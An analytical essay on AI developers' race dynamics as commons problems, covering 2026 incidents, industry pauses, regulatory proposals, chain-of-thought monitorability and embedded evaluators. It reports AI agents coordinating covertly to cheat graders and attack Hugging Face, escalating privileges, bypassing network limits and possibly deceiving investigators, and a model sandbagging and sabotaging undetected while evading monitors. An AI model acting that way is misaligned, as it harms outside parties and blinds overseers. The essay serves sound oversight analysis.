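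According to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, about 1,200 agents used the board and posted more than 70,000 messages, although they weren't supposed to communicate at all. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Each agent had its own task, and some were impossible. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the agents looked for ways to cheat and delegated work to one another to learn how to fool the automated system that judged their answers. The attack became part of that effort.

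Agents pressed one another to give up their own tasks for the "collective", and some did. The message board worked like a public good for the agents, so selfish agents would have read everything, posted nothing and worked on their own tasks. That free-riding would have made the attack smaller.

That contrasts with the self-protective voters on Rehm's lake. But Rehm also found that adding one sentence to the ballot could raise agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5 to 91 percent, and that appeals to community duty raised it most. If messages from other agents have a similar effect, a group could persuade its members to make sacrifices that none would make alone. Nobody has tested this on the models involved in the attack.

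The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than any explanation of why the agents cooperated. The investigators had six days and limited records, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They found it unreliable for this work and couldn't rule out that it had deceived them.

Agents have taken other resources that nobody assigned to them. CBS News, citing OpenAI's account, reports that in a separate incident the company's agents gave themselves greater privileges in software that OpenAI hosted and attacked its internal networks. Other researchers found about 18,000 messages between agents on an obscure German wiki, which OpenAI's agents had been using as a message board since May. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models entered outside networks during internal tests.

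In these cases, agents used access and server space that belonged to someone else. This is closer to trespass than to overfishing, because the resource had an owner who tried and failed to keep them out. Better security would help even if the agents were perfectly considerate towards one another.

### One owner or many

| | Shared energy reserve | Lake that can't feed everyone | OpenAI agents' message board |
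|---|---|---|---|
| Is use rival? | Yes | Yes | No. Any number of agents could read a post |
| Can anyone exclude users? | Not in the experiment, though a meter could | Only by expelling a member | Yes, the company running the agents, once it knew |
| Does restraint benefit others who would rather not restrain themselves? | Yes. Energy left in the reserve helps it refill | Yes, but moderate restraint can't save all five | No. The agents shared willingly, and the attack harmed outsiders |
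| Enforcement, or a quarrel over power? | A cap on each agent's draw cures it | A quarrel over who must leave | The owner has to control its agents, who had nothing to settle among themselves |

If one company owns all the agents that share a resource, it can solve the commons problem with a quota. In the energy example, a cap of 2.29 kWh a night for each agent would keep the reserve at 30. The company has an incentive to set that cap because it bears the whole loss if the reserve runs out. But a quota works only if the company can enforce it. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart, and they still found a way to communicate.

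Agents with different owners are harder to restrain. Willis and colleagues describe an online service that many people's assistants use at once. If too many assistants send requests as fast as they can, the service slows down for everybody, but if only one assistant holds back, it just makes its own user wait. The assistants can't identify one another or negotiate, and they act too often for their users to approve each request.

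The owner of the service can still charge for requests or limit each account, provided that users can't easily open more accounts. Open infrastructure has no such controls. Willis and colleagues note that AI companies' crawlers, competing to collect training data, have accidentally knocked small code-hosting sites offline. The question of whether access can be restricted arises again on a larger scale with the supply of chips and electricity, which limits all of these agents together.

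Discussion and shared rules helped agents protect a common resource, so an owner might reasonably let its agents talk. But communication also lets them act together against outsiders, so the owner would have to monitor it. METR's investigators judged it completely infeasible to read the Hugging Face records by hand in the time they had.

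## What developers did about racing, 2023 to 2026

The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to stop some of its training. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each held back models and proposed industry-wide limits. Their conduct is evidence about why companies race, because the commons and bargaining explanations predict different behavior.

Companies that free-ride on shared safety would likely slow down less on their own than they would accept under a common rule, and their rivals would likely benefit from the extra safety without slowing down themselves. Companies that are only protecting themselves would likely stop after their own accidents and restart once they had fixed the cause. Established companies that use safety to hold back competitors would likely ask for rules that burden others more than themselves.

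### Promises that depend on rivals

In March 2023, Elon Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and many others signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to the Indian Express article *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, neither Amodei nor Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, signed it. None of the leading laboratories announced a pause.

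This looks like free-riding, but Amodei (2026) explains it differently in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. A company that thinks nobody would gain from a joint pause isn't free-riding when it carries on. It is more like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model when the hazard is low and both prefer to race. The explanation is also convenient for Amodei's company, Anthropic, which was trying to catch up with OpenAI.

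Developers wrote policies that tied their precautions to what their models could do. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

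A model is just as dangerous when a rival is close behind, but its developer loses more by holding it back. The revision is therefore good evidence that competition limits restraint. It doesn't prove that Anthropic put profit first, since a company that cared only about safety might add the same condition. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when one of two tied firms slows down, it falls behind and the danger stays the same.

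Anthropic later offered to slow down if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, dismisses this as "a pledge that never has to be kept", since at least one rival will always refuse. But the offer resembles the mediator in CoopEval, except that nobody could have enforced the deal once all the companies had accepted it.

### Accidents, pauses and a call to slow down

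In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies described something very close to a social dilemma. They wrote that the world may need to buy time to deal with emerging risks, but that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. But they gave up little by signing, and the statement requested the ability to slow down rather than an actual slowdown.

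That summer, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, for a little more than two weeks, according to the Indian Express. Anthropic, whose models had also entered outside networks during tests, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Each company had a reason to secure its own systems regardless of what its rivals did.

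On 12 September, Amodei called for a slower pace across the industry. He argued that AI was speeding up its own development, and that a more capable swarm like the one at Hugging Face could cause catastrophic damage. He urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. His plan had three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
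- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, and Altman promised the same on the day the essay appeared. This commitment did not require either company to slow down. Musk backed the call, and Hassabis supported its direction but said the details needed work.

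Later that month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because an agent had bypassed network restrictions during training and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

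OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Gan expects to have little effect on speed. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company backing out of a voluntary commitment is enough to endanger the public. If each of the six signatories independently had a 90 percent chance of keeping its word, the chance that all six would do so would be about 53 percent.

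### Two proposals on 30 November

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for a federal law and described the steps Anthropic was already taking voluntarily. The company had postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment with human values. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

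Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of people into security, alignment and monitoring, planned to move well over 100 more, and would continue smaller-scale research. The company also put off the general release of some frontier models until it could detect misuse more reliably.

Amodei asked for a law with five elements:

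- Companies assess the risks of a model before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties test models and can block dangerous ones.
- Outside evaluators work inside each company.
- Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.
- Regulators can stop training or deployment when a model's capabilities pass set limits without matching improvements in safety.

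The waiting period is meant to keep AI from improving itself faster than people can study it. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for its own models, with an exemption for safety work. That month, METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*.

A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. Developers would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and at the first they would have to show that people can still monitor what the models do.

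Altman and Brockman want to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the actual next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model might have a perplexity of 6. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without crossing a threshold.

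The proposals differ mainly in who would enforce them. Amodei wants a law, while Altman and Brockman want shared standards and name no verifier or penalty. Shared standards could be enough in an assurance game. Altman and Brockman describe that situation when they write that OpenAI makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. But the companies would still need a way to check on one another, and in a prisoner's dilemma they would also need penalties.

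### Who paid and who followed

| Act | Who bore the cost | Did rivals match it? | Most plausible trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | Almost nobody | Staff from several companies signed | Faster progress and competitive pressure |
| OpenAI's August pause | OpenAI | Anthropic paused some training, after breaches of its own | The Hugging Face attack |
| Admitting outside evaluators, September | Each company that admits them | OpenAI promised to, the same day | Shared concern after the attack |
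| OpenAI's September pause and shelved release | OpenAI | No. Anthropic and Google kept releasing models | Its own agents' behaviour |
| White House Accord | Little cost to anyone | Six companies signed | Public alarm, with no federal law in prospect |
| Anthropic's delay, November | Anthropic | OpenAI replied with a proposal | Fear of theft and misalignment |

Developers quickly matched rivals' commitments that cost little, but they didn't join rivals in expensive delays. The free-rider account predicts this pattern, but it would also appear if each company paused only to fix its own problems.

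It is hard to judge how much Anthropic sacrificed by delaying its next model. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial in a race" where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. But in Gan's model, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5, so falling six weeks behind two equal rivals would lower its chance of winning the prize only from 33 to about 31 percent.

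Investors didn't seem to mind the delay either. Anthropic's shares, listed on 19 November, rose 7 to 10 percent on the day of the essay. But Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay.

The blog's author also points out that outsiders can't check the original training date or decide when the safety work is finished. He accepts that Anthropic did delay something, because it disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

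Anthropic may have given up more earlier in the year. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is his own estimate, but four months is a long delay when competitors are this close.

### Shared risk, self-protection or advantage

OpenAI's pauses look most like self-protection. Its agents harmed another company, and investigators could trace the attack to OpenAI. Askell and colleagues expect courts and customers to make a developer careful when harm can be traced to it. OpenAI's response to accidents like these is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a shared catastrophic risk.

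Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of concern about shared risk, since no accident prompted it. The waiting periods also fit the free-rider account closely. Anthropic accepts 14 days on its own but wants a law that would make everyone wait four to six times as long. Amodei calls the 14 days a starting point and may lengthen it. Still, if Anthropic expected to gain from a longer wait whatever its rivals did, it would not need a law.

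Free-riding can explain the race only if the companies would prefer to slow down together. In January, Amodei agreed that he would prefer to pause if all his competitors did too. In November he called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. His other reasons were AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely, and both would still apply if everyone stopped. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. Amodei's essays show that he wants a slower race, but not that he wants it to stop.

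Critics think the proposed rules mainly serve Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that regulation designed for laboratories with many lawyers lets them write the rules and keep others out. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, makes a related complaint about models that anyone can download and run. Anthropic releases none and was the only leading laboratory that did not sign a July letter defending them.

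Some of Amodei's requests fit this reading. Audits cost a large company proportionally less than they cost a newcomer, and blocking chip exports to China would weaken foreign rivals. But the waiting period would hurt Anthropic, which relies heavily on AI for its research. Amodei also opposes using federal law to stop states passing stricter rules, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the regulations. A company mainly seeking protection would probably have asked for the opposite.

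A company that would benefit from a common limit may still be tempted to free-ride on it. It also has a reason to push for the version that suits it best, as states do in Fearon's account when they bargain over an agreement before enforcing it.

Existing law explains little of what happened before November. Amodei wrote in June that the state laws Anthropic had supported, in California, New York and Illinois, were about transparency, and he called for binding tests instead. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats take control of Congress in January, so the expectation of a new law could explain the timing of the two November proposals. It explains Anthropic's delay less well, because the company disclosed the delay before the elections.

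Competition can also reward restraint. Amodei says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. This "race to the top" turns some safety work into a private benefit. But Mowshowitz suspects candidates may cite whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. The incentive also works best for practices that recruits can see. Staying ahead makes Anthropic's example more influential, but Amodei admits that it also speeds up the whole field.

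### Would Chinese developers overtake?

A limit on American companies might move the race elsewhere. Economists call this leakage, as when a factory escapes a pollution law by moving abroad. President Donald Trump uses this possibility to argue for lighter rules. Amodei puts the American lead over major Chinese developers at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. If a 90-day wait stopped all progress, two such waits would use up a six-month lead, but companies could keep doing research with their older models while they waited.

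Chinese developers might also slow down, because they learn from American models. They can train on an American model's answers (distillation) or buy training data more cheaply a few months after American companies did. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind without leading American models to follow. Its author concludes that the United States may not need an agreement with China to regulate its own companies.

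These figures rely partly on the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. It estimates that leading American laboratories have 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should give them a 13-month lead, and that Chinese laboratories recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation. Since 16 is four doublings, each halving of the advantage would shorten the lead by roughly 3.25 months. The table extends this calculation, with results in months.

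| Computing power American companies give up | Lead from computing power | Lead if copying always recovers 6.5 months | Lead if copying always recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Half | 9.75 | 3.25 | 4.9 |
| Three quarters | 6.5 | 0 | 3.25 |

The last column is probably more accurate, because a shorter lead leaves Chinese developers less to copy. Under either assumption, American companies could give up half their computing power and stay ahead. Giving up three quarters would be much riskier, especially since the evidence on distillation is limited.

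If American companies kept each new model private for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of fresh material, and the real gap might stay the same or even widen. American companies would lose revenue, though according to ChinaTalk, probably not all of it would go to Chinese rivals.

Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences against copying have cut the data that distillers collect from its models by 90 to 99 percent, although it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, China will fall further behind, but a slowdown in the United States will also do less to slow China.

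China's stated response has been hostile. *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and "exclude China from the global AI governance system", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. An editorial isn't a negotiating position, and the two governments have since taken steps towards a hotline for AI incidents. But Amodei called for tighter controls on chips alongside a slowdown, and Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI, so Beijing has grounds to see the proposed limit as a way to preserve the American lead.

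The four-question test separates a slowdown among American companies from one that includes China.

| | Among American companies | Between the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Is use rival? | Safety isn't, but customers are | Safety isn't, but a strategic lead is |
| Can anyone exclude users? | Not from safety | Not from safety, but the United States can withhold chips |
| Does restraint benefit others who would rather not restrain themselves? | Yes. Rivals gain safety and time to catch up | Yes, though a US slowdown also gives China less to copy |
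| Enforcement, or a quarrel over power? | A law that binds every company would remove most of the problem | A quarrel over whose lead the limit would preserve |

The United States could offer China access to chips in return for accepting a limit, but that would shrink the lead Amodei wants to use to make room for caution.

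## Shared oversight as a common good

A limit on AI development, whether or not it included China, would work only if people could see what developers and their models were doing. To see this, companies, regulators and the public rely on models' written reasoning, independent evaluators, incident reports, and trust in what companies say about safety. Some of these are public goods, and others can be depleted.

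| | Readable reasoning | Evaluators' time and access | Incident reports | Trust in safety claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is use rival? | No. Many people can read the same text | Yes. An evaluator busy at one company can't help another | No. Every developer can learn from the same report | Yes. One company's false claims make people doubt the others |
| Can anyone exclude users? | Yes from the text, no from the safety it brings | Yes. Companies decide whom to admit | Not once a report is public | Hardly. The public may judge the industry as a whole |
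| Does restraint benefit others who would rather not restrain themselves? | Yes. One developer pays to keep it, and all are safer | Yes. Openness reassures everyone but exposes the company | Yes. The company that reports takes the blame, and others learn | Yes. Honest claims protect every company's credibility |
| Enforcement, or a quarrel over power? | A common standard could cure it | Partly a quarrel over who controls the findings | A duty to report cures most of it | Outside checks on claims cure most of it |

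The investigation of the Hugging Face attack let every developer check whether its own agents were communicating in the same way. But publicity hurts the company involved. California has sued OpenAI, and its attorney general said the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company that fears such lawsuits has a reason to keep quiet about its next incident, but its silence leaves other developers less prepared.

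Companies can use up public trust much as boats use up a fishery. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* warns of "safety-washing", or describing gains in capability as gains in safety. A company that does this improves its own image but makes people less willing to believe any company.

### Why models put their reasoning in writing

Reasoning models write out their thinking, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. An automated monitor can read this text and flag signs of misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) urged developers to preserve this way of monitoring their models. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

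They explain that on hard tasks, models have to write out some of their reasoning. Most leading models are Transformers, which pass text through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token (a word or part of a word). Results move only from earlier layers to later ones, so earlier layers can use a later layer's result only if the model writes it down and reads it on the next pass. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has 100 layers and each step of reasoning takes ten. It can do ten steps per pass, so a task with 50 sequential steps requires it to write down at least four intermediate results.

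Because models learn language from people, they mostly use words as people do, so a monitor can understand what they write. Korbak and colleagues note that models about to cheat have written things like "Let's hack".

Models also tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. This tendency is a weaker safeguard, since a model could write something harmless while reasoning silently, and some dangerous acts may need little reasoning. Still, OpenAI researchers found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that monitors did better when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

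### How training makes reasoning harder to read

Korbak and colleagues identify several ways in which developers could lose this advantage:

- Rewarding only correct answers. With enough of this training, a model's wording may drift away from ordinary language.
- Rewarding the reasoning itself for being short, tidy or inoffensive. The model may then write what scores well instead of what it is using to decide.
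- Rewarding answers that look good. The same network produces the answer and the reasoning, so training one can change the other.
- Adopting designs that let a model take more steps before it writes anything. If the model above ran text through its layers four times per token, it could take 40 steps in silence, and the 50-step task would force it to write only one intermediate result.

A developer that penalises a model whenever a monitor finds a suspicious thought can ruin the monitor, because the model may stop writing such thoughts and keep misbehaving. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether to show users a model's reasoning, because embarrassment or legal risk could push companies to train models to write reasoning that looks safe.

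Ordinary progress can also make models harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that start from better text prediction can do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text that models wrote can also make them better at controlling what they write. These two abilities are imperfect measures of how well a monitor would do, but the researchers expect monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a 2026 post by the blogger draganover, calls for every leading developer to follow OpenAI in publishing how its models' silent reasoning grows as their predictions improve.

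### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026 the evidence was still reassuring, as the title of OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* suggests. A model that can't change how it writes its reasoning can't easily hide anything in it.

Newer models have much more control over their reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives OpenAI's results for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 1.7 percent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 percent and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9 percent.

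OpenAI acknowledged the decline in monitorability when it released Astra on 3 September. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages in innocent-looking text.

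OpenAI also found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But if those flags came partly from reading the models' reasoning, some of the improvement could reflect poorer detection.

A model with more control over its reasoning isn't necessarily deceptive. According to Inc. Russia's summary of OpenAI's November study, models with more control were no better at evading monitors in some tests. Reading a model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra to look for violations by GPT-6 Astra in simulated security tasks. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), the monitor missed 19 percent of violations when it was given only the actions and 51 percent when it was also given the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation doesn't include an explanation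 for the difference or the number of cases. The monitor may have accepted Astra's justifications.

### Who pays for readable reasoning

OpenAI has found that a small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that reasons briefly, according to Inc. Russia. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power, so a company that chooses it pays more for every query. Everyone a misbehaving model might have harmed shares the benefit. Each developer is therefore tempted to leave the expense to the others, just as each is tempted to let the others slow down.

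One developer's design choices can also influence its rivals. Astra reportedly uses a looped Transformer, which runs text through the same layers repeatedly. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

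Pachocki co-authored the 2025 paper, as Gizmodo points out, so he already knew the danger. Fourteen months later, OpenAI released a less monitorable model. It published the decline in monitorability, as the paper recommends. OpenAI may have judged the trade-off worthwhile, but a company in a social dilemma would make the same choice.

A standard would need an easy way to measure compliance. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes one, in which a language model scores whether a reader can follow the reasoning and whether the reasoning covers the steps that lead to the answer.

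Developers may also be able to repair some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. This stage improved monitoring in three kinds of test model whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. If it works cheaply on frontier models, developers will have much less reason to free-ride.

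### When the least careful developer decides the outcome

Contributions to shared safety can combine in different ways. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* distinguishes goods that depend on everyone's combined effort from weakest-link goods, which depend on whoever contributes least, and best-shot goods, which depend on whoever contributes most. Disease control is a weakest-link good because an outbreak anywhere can spread. A vaccine is closer to a best-shot good because one laboratory's success can protect everyone.

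Suppose three developers each choose an oversight effort from 0 to 3. Each unit of effort lowers a developer's own payoff by 2, and each unit of shared safety raises every developer's payoff by 3.

| Shared safety equals | Payoff to each if all choose 3 | Payoff to two that choose 3 if the third chooses 0 | Payoff to the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average effort | 3 | 0 each | 6 |
| The lowest effort (weakest link) | 3 | −6 each | 0 |
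| The highest effort (best shot) | 3 | 3 each | 9 |

The third developer gains by free-riding if safety depends on average effort, but loses if it depends on the lowest effort, because doing nothing then destroys safety that it would have enjoyed itself. The lowest-effort case is an assurance game, but a risky one for careful developers, whose effort is wasted if any rival does nothing. If the only choices are 0 and 3 and rivals decide independently, full effort is the better choice only if each rival is more than about 82 percent likely to make it too. With five developers, the figure is about 90 percent.

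The least careful developer may also be the one for which oversight is hardest. If each unit of effort cost the third developer 4, full effort would leave it with −3, so it would do nothing, and the others would have no reason to do more. A fine could force it to comply but would give it a reason to move to a country with looser rules. If the other two each paid it 2 instead, each of the three would end up with 1.

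With a best-shot good, any of the three would rather build the tool alone than go without it, but each would prefer that someone else built it. OpenAI provided a good of this kind in April 2026 with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which released data and code that any developer can use to test its own models.

Every developer's risk adds to the total risk of catastrophe, so this isn't a pure weakest-link problem. If three developers each ran an independent 1 percent risk of causing a catastrophe, the total would be about 3 percent. If one of them ran a 20 percent risk instead, the total would be about 22 percent, and it would still be 20 percent if the other two eliminated their own risk.

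### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could show each developer that the others are making an effort. Amodei and Altman have promised to give evaluators the same access as employees, and the signatories of the White House Accord pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for it, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits, which would use their own money.

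OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro describes their tasks.

| Evaluator | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
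| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |

Transluce's staff will work on site for six weeks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's promise. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, who objects that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's staff, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

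Employees may hesitate to talk anyway. In the autumn, OpenAI fired Korbak and Balesni, who had joined the company after leading the 2025 paper. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that both men believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account and says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

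Evaluators are scarce, and the companies may make them scarcer. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes talks about barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but make it harder to compare companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined several developers, each of which gave it access to internal models and their raw reasoning.

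The companies and evaluators have also bargained over publication. According to Reuters' sources, Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic says this doesn't describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish. It reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI says it removes only confidential information. A law requiring audits could set these terms for every company at once.

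Rivals can also inspect one another. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests on each other's public models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. If one company refused to cooperate, the other could withdraw its own cooperation. However, tests of public models reveal little about the models a company uses internally.

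### Shared responsibility and blurred accountability

Calling safety a global public good can suggest that everyone is equally responsible for it. The Oxford researchers warn that this could weaken the accountability of the few developers and governments that can do the most about it. A country that only buys AI, for example, can't keep a model's reasoning readable. The researchers add that companies may invest less in safety research if others expect them to share the results, and that states may refuse to share research that also makes AI more capable.

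They suggest starting with national rules and building up to international ones. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, for example, led to safety improvements in the United States before it contributed to international standards. This approach suits efforts to keep AI models' reasoning readable, because a regulator can easily identify the company that chose a model's design. But a national rule can't protect anyone from a careless developer in another country.

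### Developers' own reasons to keep oversight working

Developers also need oversight for themselves, because a company that can't tell what its agents are planning will struggle to trust them with its code, servers or research. OpenAI calls preserving monitorability a "core goal" and monitors all use of tools by Astra's outside customers, which it says takes significant computing power. Gizmodo reports that, according to OpenAI, reading models' reasoning has helped its researchers reduce misbehaviour.

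Economists call a group privileged if at least one member gains enough from a public good to provide it alone. The three developers in the best-shot example are such a group, and large AI companies may also be one for monitoring tools. A free-riding account that predicted no investment in oversight would be wrong.

But a company's private reasons for keeping its models' reasoning readable are strongest where this helps catch failures that would hurt the company itself, and they may weaken if it finds another way to check its models. Financial Express reports that OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring, which looks for signs of misbehaviour in a network's internal signals. This could replace readable reasoning for OpenAI, but outside evaluators could use it only if the company gave them access to the network.

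In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki published figures on how well the company's models predict text. The figures help competitors, but he considered shared safety measures more urgent than protecting OpenAI's advantage. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* describes his proposal that developers agree on limits they won't cross until monitoring reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. He expects AI to help with monitoring research, but probably not fast enough to keep up as the models improve.

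## When competition for compute, chips and electricity is a commons problem

Any number of people can read a model's reasoning, but a chip in use for one company's training run can't be used for another's. Developers need huge numbers of chips, and the data centres that house them need electricity and water. Only some of these scarce inputs are shared.

| Input | Is use rival? | Can anyone exclude users? | Does restraint benefit others who would rather not restrain themselves? | Enforcement, or a quarrel over power? |
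|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and cloud time | Yes | Yes. Sellers choose their customers | Yes, but mainly by weakening a competitor | Prices settle who gets them |
| Spare grid capacity | Yes | Only if the rules let the operator refuse users or cut them off first | Yes. Everyone keeps a larger reserve | Charges and curtailment rules cure most of it |
| Places in a connection queue | Yes | Yes, once a place costs something | Yes. Fewer speculative requests mean shorter waits | Deposits cure much of it |
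| Water and clean air | Yes | Easily for piped water, hardly for aquifers or the atmosphere | Yes | Limits and fees cure it |
| Advanced chips, between rival states | Yes | Yes. Exporting states can withhold them | Selling strengthens the rival | A quarrel over power |

### Chips, cloud time and turbines

Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, decides whom to supply, and a cloud company can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. When chips are scarce, prices rise and waiting lists grow. A developer that can't get enough has lost out to other buyers, but nobody has overused a shared resource.

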